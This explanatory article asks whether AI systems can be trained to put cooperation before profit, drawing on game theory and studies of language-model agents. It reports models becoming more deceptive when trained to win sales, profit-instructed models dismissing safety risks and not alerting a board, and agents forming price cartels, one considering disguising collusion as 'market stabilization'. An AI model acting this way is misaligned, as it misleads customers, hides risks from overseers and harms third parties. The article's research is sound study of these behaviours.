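# Can AI systems be trained to put cooperation before profit?

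## What does it mean to train an AI system for cooperation or for profit?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text. Companies increasingly use these models as agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps. Agents answer customers, order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers. An agent works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, but its actions also affect others, such as a customer who wants a refund or a rival firm. Anyone whose interests a system affects is a stakeholder, whether or not they use the system or pay for it.

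Businesses mostly want their agents to earn money. Cooperative AI researchers have a different aim, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes as helping people and machines find ways to "improve their joint welfare". Whether a developer (the company that trains a model) could build that aim into a model depends on how models acquire goals.

### Where a goal enters a language model

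An AI system's priority on cooperation or profit can come from four places: the pretraining data, the reward in reinforcement learning, the written principles that some developers use in training, and the instruction that the finished model receives when someone uses it.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the result to "a sophisticated autocomplete" in its notice on model training. Nobody writes a goal into the model at this stage. But the text is full of people who haggle, keep promises, cheat and advertise, and a model that can predict such text can draw on all of that conduct. A developer could select text that shows more of the conduct it wants, but this gives only rough control, because the model still learns to predict whatever the remaining text contains.

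Reinforcement learning is more direct. The model produces answers or actions, each one receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. At Anthropic, human reviewers supply part of this feedback by comparing several responses to the same prompt and judging them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The reward could also come from a program that checks whether code runs, or from the amount of money a simulated shop has at closing time. Reward is the plainest example of a training objective, the quantity that training adjusts a model to increase. A developer who sets the reward equal to one firm's earnings trains the model on a profit objective. If the developer adds the customers' gains to the reward, the objective becomes cooperative, because it also counts benefits to people other than the firm the agent acts for.

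Written principles shape the model less directly. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and during training the model uses the principles in it to criticise and revise its own responses (Fortune, 2026). When Anthropic published the current version in January 2026, it explained that Claude also uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and that the company can train later models on that material. One sentence about honesty can thus become thousands of training examples. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a comparable document, the Model Spec. The company announced the latest revision in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and organised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

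Instructions come last, after training, and change nothing inside the model. A company that builds a product on a model (the deployer) writes a standing instruction in ordinary words, and users add their own requests. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, businesses that build applications direct the model within those boundaries, and users direct it within the room that remains.

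General-purpose language models are usually given the goal of maximising profit as an instruction, after training has ended. A shopkeeper who wants an agent to run an online store rents a model that somebody else has trained and types in what she wants. If she deletes the instruction to maximise profit, the model no longer has that goal. By contrast, a firm can train a pricing program from scratch with the firm's profit as the reward. For the shopkeeper's model, the question of whether AI systems can be trained to put cooperation first is about the training that took place before she typed anything.

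Training shapes how a model carries out an instruction to maximise profit. Given the same instruction, one model may lie to a customer about a refund while another tells the truth and loses the sale. Anthropic tries to settle such cases in advance. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, from third parties, whose interests should count even though their instructions do not. This adds a cooperative element to the training of a commercial model, though a loose one, because Anthropic sets no numerical weight for a third party's interests.

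OpenAI is warier of giving its models a broad social goal. The company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should instead follow a chain of command, which an earlier OpenAI account ranks as platform, developer, then user. OpenAI argues that if it trained a model to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Any cooperative objective raises a similar concern, because someone has to decide whose gains count, and for a widely used model that is a private company.

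Business motives already play some part in training. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Anthropic has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated October 2025, included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims. These are not profit objectives in the strict sense, because neither company describes training its models to increase a measure of earnings. Training also doesn't always produce what the developer intends, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document they wrote.

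### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect (act selfishly). The payoffs below are the ones *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test language models. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

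| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For example, two firms might each have 1 unit of money. Either can spend its unit preparing technical data that is worth 2 to the other firm and nothing to itself. If both do so, each ends with data worth 2. If neither does, each keeps its 1. If only one does, it ends with nothing, and the other has its original 1 plus data worth 2.

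If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets A one more in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs, so two players who each reason correctly about their own interest both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating.

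The exact numbers matter less than two general conditions. Write T for the payoff of a lone defector, R for what each player gets when both cooperate, P for what each gets when both defect, and S for the payoff of a lone cooperator. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) gives the conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The numbers here meet both, since 3 > 2 > 1 > 0 and 4 > 3. The second condition ensures that two players who meet repeatedly do better by cooperating every time than by taking turns exploiting each other.

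As this reasoning predicts, all six language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected every time in the plain, single-shot games. But the researchers had given the models selfish goals, so the result doesn't show how they would play without them.

Now change the objective. Suppose a developer trains A to maximise its own payoff plus some weight *w* times B's payoff. If B cooperates, A scores 2 + 2*w* for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If B defects, A scores 3*w* for cooperating and 1 + *w* for defecting. Work through either comparison and the answer is the same: cooperation scores higher when *w* is greater than one half. So in this game A does not have to value B's payoff as highly as its own. Anything over half will do. (Real deals come without a table of payoffs, which is one reason why training agents on cooperative rewards is harder than this arithmetic.)

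A welfare function combines the payoffs of several parties into one number to be maximised. The simplest is the sum, which A maximises when *w* equals 1. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on social dilemmas among learning agents, uses the sum as its measure of a good outcome. The sum is 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for one-sided cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. Another welfare function counts only the lowest payoff, which is 2, 0 and 1 in the same three cases. Both functions rank mutual cooperation highest, but the first ranks one-sided cooperation above mutual defection and the second ranks it below. Two developers could therefore both say they had trained a model for cooperation when they had trained it for different goals.

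Another way to get cooperation is to leave the agents as selfish as they were and change the game. A mechanism is a set of rules, such as contracts or reputation records, that changes what each party gains from its actions. If a contract makes defectors pay compensation, an agent that cares only about its own payoff may cooperate because it now gains more by doing so. Dafoe and colleagues make a related distinction between an individual, who wants to do well among others, and a planner, who wants the whole population to do well and works mainly through rules and institutions. Training an agent and writing rules for it are separate ways to get cooperation, and a developer controls only the training.

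### Altruism and obedience

Altruism means accepting a loss so that somebody else gains. A player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma while knowing that the other will defect is an altruist, because it gives up 1 and the other player gains 2. Cooperation, as Dafoe and colleagues use the term, is about joint gain, and its motive can be entirely selfish. A supplier that delivers on time because it wants next year's order is cooperating to make money. A developer can therefore want cooperative agents without wanting self-sacrificing ones. But it can be hard to tell from a single deal which kind an agent is. An agent with *w* above one half cooperates whatever the other side does, so its principal gets 0 against a selfish opponent.

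An agent can obey its principal perfectly and still not cooperate with other agents. Suppose two principals each tell their agent, "Get me as much as you can," and both agents understand and obey. Both defect, and the principals end up with 1 each, the lowest total in the table. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a principal and its agent a "vertical" problem and the relation among several principals a "horizontal" one, and they consider horizontal problems central to cooperative AI. AI alignment research works mainly on the vertical problem, and progress there does not by itself produce cooperation. A cooperative agent can still be obedient, since a principal can tell its agent to cooperate.

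### Two sellers and their customers

So far the game has affected only its two players. Suppose they are two shops that sell the same product. Cooperating now means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The profits are the same as before: 2 each if both keep prices high, 1 each if both cut them, and, if only one cuts, 3 for that shop and 0 for the other. Suppose also that low prices at both shops are worth 3 in total to customers, compared with high prices. That is more than the 2 that the shops lose between them, because some people who could not afford the product now buy it.

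| | Both sellers together | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both prices high** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Both prices low** | 2 | 3 | 5 |

An agent trained to give full weight to the other seller's payoff, and none to the customers', keeps the price high. The two sellers are cooperating, but this is also collusion, which is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others, and competition law forbids firms to agree on it. Dafoe and colleagues list price-fixing among the possible harms of cooperative AI, along with students sharing answers in an exam. They also point out that adding a third player to a contest usually gives two of the players a chance to cooperate, "if only against the third player". They cite economists and legal scholars who have argued that pricing algorithms could raise the risk of collusion even without explicit communication between firms.

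An agent that pursues only its own shop's profit undercuts the rival. The rival's agent does the same, prices fall, and the customers gain more than the sellers lose. Here the selfish objective produces the better result for the larger group, which is the usual economic case for competition. An agent trained on the sum of everybody's payoffs would also favour low prices, because they increase that sum.

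Calling an objective "cooperative" therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the group. Profit and cooperation also aren't simple opposites, because joint profit is a cooperative objective for the two sellers, and private profit can serve the customers better than the sellers' cooperation does. Adding another party to the group can reverse the answer again. Suppose the shops fund their price cuts by paying a supplier less, and the supplier loses 2. The total for low prices then drops from 5 to 3, below the total of 4 for high prices.

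## How have proposals for cooperative AI objectives been framed?

Researchers who want AI systems to cooperate disagree about what has to change. Some want to give the agent better social skills or different inclinations. Game theorists tend to leave the agent selfish and change what it gains from each action. Designers from outside AI ask who gets to choose the goal. In 2026, a group of researchers argued that no goal given to a single system can secure cooperation by itself.

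### The cooperative AI research programme

Computer scientists have studied programs that interact with one another since the 1970s. In 1997, Sarit Kraus argued that they should pay more attention to agents whose interests partly conflict, and not only to teams with one shared goal. Machine learning researchers concentrated on contests. Their best-known successes came in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Using a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

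Two research agendas published in 2020 proposed work to address this complaint. In January, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) laid out ways to avoid conflict between highly capable AI systems, drawing on international relations and game theory. In December, Dafoe and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google's laboratory DeepMind, published their agenda for a workshop at a large machine learning conference and named the field Cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation now funds research in the field.

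Dafoe and colleagues proposed improving the cooperative skills of AI systems while taking "the fundamental preferences of agents as given" and leaving changes to those preferences to alignment research. They thought that agents with ordinary, partly selfish goals miss many deals that would benefit everyone involved because they lack the skills to reach them. Training an agent to value other parties' gains would go beyond this proposal.

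### Being able to cooperate and being inclined to

The skills fall into four groups: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms or courts. For example, a self-driving car in busy traffic may need to cross several lanes. Another driver would make room, but only if the car will keep moving and not settle in front of her. If the car can make a promise she believes, both get where they are going, even if the car's software has no concern for her.

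The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes between what a system can do, its capabilities, and what it tends to do, its propensities. Propensities include spite and an attachment to some idea of fairness. For example, a purchasing agent might be able to find a contract that benefits both firms but propose only contracts that favor its own firm at the supplier's expense, while an agent more inclined to cooperate might never find a contract that benefits both.

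The skills that help an agent cooperate also help it exploit others. To bargain well, an agent has to work out what the other side needs, which also reveals where the other side is weak. An agent that learns to send messages others believe has learned much of what it needs to deceive them. The ability to make commitments lets an agent make credible threats as well as promises.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course on the field, describes two friends who choose separately between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Both get nothing if they end up apart. If both choose Bach, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, and if both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed. If the first player is a program that learns by trial and error, and the second knows this, the second can always choose Stravinsky. The first never earns anything from Bach and learns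 to choose Stravinsky too, so the second then gets 2 every time. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and in principle the same technique could teach a selfish learner to cooperate.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. But this holds only if the skill is widely shared. A company whose negotiating agent is far better than any its customers can afford gets a coercive advantage that they can't offset.

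A developer has to decide which inclinations to train. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli lists 27 properties that could affect how agents deal with one another, including altruism, patience and trustworthiness, but also coerciveness and deception. Tilli makes no claim about which are desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it operates. The aim is to measure properties one at a time and learn which lead to good outcomes, since play in a simple prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence of conduct in a real market. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents.

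The Cooperative AI Foundation is looking for agents that reach mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present, though nobody has yet settled on a formal definition of such an agent. The foundation does not want an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, as one with a fixed weight *w* above one half does. Few companies would deploy an agent like that, because others could exploit it.

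### Changing what agents gain

David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, treated the problem as one of incentives. *Training Artificial Intelligence to Compromise* (Conn, 2016) reports that he asked how to "construct rewards for individual AIs, such that the combined system is well behaved". The example was a self-driving car turning left across traffic, with one program to steer, another to control the speed and others to watch for obstacles. Each program learns from its own reward, and the designer has to set those rewards so that the programs together get the car across without a crash. Parkes borrowed from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people produce the result a designer wants.

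One approach still changes training objectives, but the designer judges each reward by what the whole system does. This suits a carmaker, who controls every reward in the car, but no single designer controls all the rewards of agents built by competing firms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently. The paper does see some room for training. For instance, developers might reduce vengefulness, or a habit of seeing every deal as a contest, by changing the human-written data that models learn from.

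*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows that even a small conflict of interest can ruin an outcome. In its example, two AI agents each provide half of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus. The agent that chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other agent then does better by dropping to 5, and this continues until both choose 0 and each gets 2.

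The slide stops at 0, because an agent that raises its quality alone loses its bonus and the service stays at 0. Each agent ends with a payoff of 2. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It is the game's only equilibrium and the worst outcome for the people who use the service. A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but a much smaller bonus has the same effect if the agents can choose quality in finer steps, since an agent then loses less with each undercut.

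Conitzer and Oesterheld look for ways to get agents to cooperate without changing their goals. Some are familiar, such as repeated dealings in which an agent that cheats loses future business. Others apply mainly to software agents, which can sometimes read each other's code. Oesterheld has designed a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates unconditionally 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one simulation hits the 1 per cent case and cooperates. Each simulation above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate. The program defects 99 per cent of the time against an opponent that always defects.

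Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes recent work comparing cooperation mechanisms among language-model agents. If this approach is right, the people who write a marketplace's rules may have more influence on cooperation than those who train the models that trade in it.

### Giving affected people a say

When two shops both keep their prices high, their customers lose but, unlike the agents in these games, have no move to make. Two traditions older than cooperative AI start with people who are affected by decisions they have no part in. Stakeholder theory, which the management scholar R. Edward Freeman set out in 1984, holds that managers should attend to every group a firm affects, not only its shareholders. Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions so that employees could help shape the computer systems that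 would change their jobs.

For AI, this implies that the people a system affects should help decide its purpose. For example, a retailer's customers, staff and suppliers would help choose an agent's reward before the retailer trained it. Cooperation here means fair treatment, which can differ from joint gain. If a supplier was entitled to better, a contract that ruins it is a failure even when the contract raises total income and so counts as a joint gain.

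Dafoe and colleagues treat harm to people outside the cooperating group as a possible side effect, while stakeholder theorists treat it as the main question. Giving people a say does not resolve that question, because customers want low prices, suppliers want high ones, and somebody still has to turn both demands into a training objective.

### Cooperation as a property of the whole group

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) doubt that the answer lies in any one system's objective. One of them, Joel Leibo, also worked on the papers by Dafoe and Hammond, so the doubt comes from within the field. They call current AI development solipsistic because developers train and test a system as if it were alone in the world. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, then from a fixed reward model (a program that stands in for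 human judges), and then faces fixed tests. Unlike people, institutions and other AI systems, none of these reacts to the model.

One proposal opens with a scenario set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to guarantee their users a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices surge for tables that do not exist. Hundreds of people cannot get dinner while fully booked restaurants have empty tables, even though every reservation system has met its objective.

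The argument starts from the claim that other parties adapt once a system is in use. Drivers change their habits when insurers monitor their driving to set premiums. Organisations rewrite their rules, and rival programs are retrained.

Training data therefore mislead, because they record how others behaved before the system arrived. Let θ stand for a setting that training adjusts, J for how well the system does in use, and πⱼ for the behaviour of another party, j. A small change in θ affects J in two ways:

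dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + Σⱼ (∂J/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ)

The first term is the gain if everyone else carries on as before, which is all that past data can show. The sum is what the system gains or loses as others respond. Trivedi and colleagues show that if these responses hurt the system enough, the sum outweighs the first term. Further training then improves the system's results on past data but worsens its results in the world. They call this property self-undermining.

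In the simple case of the two shops, past data show the rival keeping its price high, so an agent expects to earn 3 instead of 2 by cutting its own price. The rival then cuts its price too, and the agent ends up with 1.

The quality game had only one equilibrium, but most situations with many parties have several, some much better than others. A powerful new system can move a society from a good equilibrium to a bad one, and habits and infrastructure can make it hard to return. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. On that definition, cooperation is a property of the group, not of any individual agent.

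Proponents of cooperative AI objectives think that even a very clever system could not predict how everyone will respond. A new system creates situations that have no precedent in the data, people react to predictions about themselves, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. Even with perfect foresight, a system that worked out the best arrangement and imposed it would give people no chance to contest it, an objection that participatory designers would recognise. People who think an arrangement is illegitimate also stop going along with it.

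Trivedi and colleagues propose testing AI systems against parties that adapt, designing institutions along with the agents, and protecting people's ability to make their own decisions.

### Do objectives still matter?

Trivedi and colleagues sometimes write as if objectives hardly mattered, though their mathematics supports only a weaker claim. They say that getting the objective right "stops being what separates success from failure" once a system works among others that respond to it.

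The result about self-undermining assumes that other parties' responses hurt the system. That is likely if the system exploits them, but it is not always true. Suppose two firms can exchange technical data, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, and one firm's agent copies whatever the other firm's agent did in the previous round. The other agent has been defecting and earning 1 a round, and now switches to cooperation. If its partner kept defecting, it would earn 0 a round. But once the partner copies the switch, the agent earns 2 a round. Past data therefore make cooperation look worse than it is. Whether responses hurt or help depends partly on how the agent behaves, and so on what its developer trained it to do.

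A self-undermining system does not always harm society either. When the two shops undercut each other, each agent destroys its own profit and the customers gain 3. The formula includes only the system's own performance.

Some of the evidence also fits the theory loosely. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps. These users adapted to the technology, but their adaptation does not make the navigation less accurate. Web search is a better example, since spammers learned to exploit Google's early ranking method and have kept adapting to each change engineers make.

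The claim that objectives are not enough has much better support. If the two agents that share a service no longer receive the bonus, and care only about quality, both choosing 7 becomes an equilibrium. But so is both choosing 0, or any matching number in between, because neither agent can improve the service by raising its own half alone. The better objective helps by removing the incentive to move towards 0, but it does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

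Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment with a similar structure. They trained one version of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which cars move left. Both versions aimed to clear the road, but together they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. A stronger model might notice the mismatch, but drivers who share a goal still can't predict from that alone which way the other will turn.

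Trivedi and colleagues also still see a role for training. In reply to the objection that developers can train cooperation like any other capability, they accept that cooperative methods exist but complain that these remain peripheral to how companies build the leading models. They ask what a system should train against, given that the world will respond to the system. A developer who answers that question still has to supply a reward.

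Trivedi and colleagues also need an objective for society as a whole, called a welfare function, because they measure the risk of deploying a system as welfare at the old equilibrium minus welfare at the new one. Their examples are the sum of everyone's payoffs and the lowest payoff, the same two measures that gave conflicting results for one-sided cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

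## What do AI systems do when they are told to make a profit?

Most of the goals that businesses now give their agents concern money, and a cooperative objective would have to replace or at least restrain those goals. Some researchers have trained models on commercial success. Others have told finished models to maximise profit, and their findings may not apply to models that are trained toward a goal.

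### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales task, a model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote two pitches for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who read both pitches, gave their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou used the pitch that most customers preferred as a training example and discarded the other. The election task used candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and the social media task used news articles and simulated readers. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

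In the simpler of their two training methods, training reduces this quantity:

L = −E[log π(m | a)]

Here a is the product description, m is the winning pitch, π(m | a) is the probability that the model writes m after reading a, and E is the average over all products. Reducing L makes the model more likely to write pitches like the winners. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch, so it can learn which parts worked.

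The formula does not depend on whether m is true. It also leaves out what customers get, even though they decide which pitch wins. They decide before they own the product, and they see only the pitches, never the description.

The table gives the results for text feedback. Each trained model competed against its own untrained version, so a model that gained nothing from training would win 50 per cent of contests. The last two columns give the share of messages that misrepresented a product or spread disinformation. GPT-4o judged which messages did so, and human evaluators checked its accuracy.

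| Task | Model | Contests won | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehood rose in five of the six rows, mostly from a low base. El and Zou report a 14.0 per cent rise in Llama's deceptive marketing, or about three more misleading pitches across the 1,024 test products. They compare this with a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, but that figure comes from the simpler training method and is a share of contests won. The matching figure for text feedback is 5.9 points, so the error makes little difference. The only large effect was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly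 tripled. In one example, a trained model's post inflated the number of deaths reported in a news article. Populist rhetoric in the election messages also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama.

El and Zou use "Moloch's bargain" to mean competitive success at the cost of good conduct, but two of their own results fit that description badly. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but hardly sold better. With the simpler training method, misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent, while the model won 50.1 per cent of its contests. El and Zou found that gains and harms rose together in 8 of 10 combinations of model and harm, but they compared only three versions of the model in each combination, one untrained and two trained. Because the comparison is with an untrained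 model, some of the change may come from further training of any kind.

Still, the effect was fairly consistent in direction, and it appeared even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Real people also responded much as the simulated customers had, preferring the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). A firm that cared only about sales would therefore have a reason to train its model this way.

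### Telling a finished model to maximise profit

In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So varied one paragraph of a model's instructions without changing its training. Each model acted as a financial assistant at Meridian, a fictional maker of cleaning products, and reviewed one of three documents for the finance chief and the board. The first reported four workplace safety incidents in a quarter, up from one and then two in the previous quarters. The second reported that near-miss accidents clustered on the third shift. The last concerned a bathroom cleaner whose eye-irritation score was on the boundary of a hazard category. In each document, an in-house expert offered a reassuring interpretation. For instance, the manager who reported the near misses attributed the cluster to a supervisor who encouraged staff to report everything.

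In the control condition, the model had company policies to follow but no overall goal. In the main condition, it also read "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability", followed by a warning against both raising false alarms and missing real risks. A third condition kept the profit goal and spelled out the costs of each error. With eight models, three documents, three conditions and 50 repetitions, the experiment had 3,600 trials.

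The profit goal raised by 6.8 percentage points the share of answers that accepted the expert's reassurance and let the risk pass. The share that recommended telling the board fell by 13.9 points, from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent, or about 167 fewer recommendations over the 1,200 trials in each condition. In the version that spelled out the costs, the first share rose by 5.4 points and the second fell by 8.4.

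More than 99 per cent of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger, with or without the profit goal, but the goal changed how they used financial arguments. Without it, 56.0 per cent of the reasoning argued that raising the alarm would save money, for example because an accident costs more than an investigation. With the goal, that fell to 46.1 per cent, and the share using financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2 to 36.1 per cent. The experiment does not measure whether Meridian would have ended up any richer. Not telling the board about a rising accident rate could easily lose the company money. If so, the profit instruction made the models' behaviour worse for the company as well as for the workers.

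So also found that models with a profit goal rated the same danger as less severe, and argues that the goal changes how a model represents the facts. The rating is weak evidence for this because, as So concedes, a model working for profit might take "severity" to mean severity for the business. The recommendations to the board are therefore the better measure.

### "Stakeholder aligned" instructions

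If profit wording has this effect, a company might try gentler wording. In a further 3,240 trials on four of the models, So removed the warnings about false alarms and missed risks and varied only the stated goal. The table shows how much each goal increased the share of dismissals compared with no goal. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the goal had no effect.

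| Goal in the instruction | Change in dismissals (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 | 0.011 |
| Sound business judgement | +7.2 | 0.027 |
| Stakeholder aligned | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 | 0.062 |
| Safety only | +0.6 | 0.93 |

The wording about stakeholders shifted judgments almost as much as the wording about profit. But mentioning stakeholders did not detectably protect workers on a dangerous shift, even though they are clearly stakeholders. Adding safety to the profit goal did not clearly help either.

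With 360 trials for each wording, though, the experiment can't reliably detect small differences between the goals. The p-values imply a standard error of about 3.3 points for the difference between any two wordings. The 1.9-point gap between the profit and stakeholder wordings is well below that. Even if the stakeholder and safety wordings had the same effect, a gap at least as large as the 5.8 points between them would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. There is therefore no evidence that the stakeholder wording works better than the profit wording, but the experiment doesn't show that the two are equally bad.

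According to So, every goal in the table except safety serves profit, but that description fits "reasonable diligence" and "stakeholder aligned" poorly. Perhaps any general business goal makes a model behave more like a manager who doesn't want to bother the board. So also argues that the models cannot simply have been following orders, because telling them to pursue safety did not make them more cautious than giving them no goal. But the company policies in every prompt already required the models to alert the board to worrying safety trends, so an instruction to pursue safety may have added little.

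The effect also varied widely between models. The profit goal raised dismissals by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. All eight models are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026. In a small follow-up, with only 10 trials for each combination of settings, the effect on o4-mini shrank from about 20 points to 3 when the model could reason for longer. If that holds up, a profit goal may have less effect on newer models that reason at length. Every model raised the alarm about clear-cut dangers, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, whatever its goal.

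### Fixing prices

The models at Meridian each read one document and didn't interact with anyone. Agents that trade with one another have more opportunities to cooperate, and a profit goal gives competing sellers a reason to cooperate against their customers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market in which three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers who compete only once undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost. If they compete repeatedly, each can keep its price high as long as the others do, and punish any seller that cuts its price.

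When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

Agents that only read a public board have made no explicit agreement. Equal prices do not prove collusion either, because competition also pushes sellers of the same product towards a single price, close to cost. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but does not give the price at which the agents matched, which would settle the question. In the version with a private channel, the agents wrote their agreement down, so collusion does not have to be inferred from prices.

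Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to how alike the agents are. Copies of one model tend to reach the same conclusion in the same situation, so each can keep its price up and find that the others have too. But this similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, they all settled on one strategy, defected at the same moment and ruined their joint result. In another test, agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

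### A year of running vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has tracked price-fixing across several generations of models. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers and setting prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

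Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier Claude models had. Claude Fable 5, released two weeks later, colluded more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs then ran 24 more games in its other business simulations, and Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would still produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

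In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered a price agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model is more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect, such as outright fraud, than misconduct that does serious harm, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both of its rivals.

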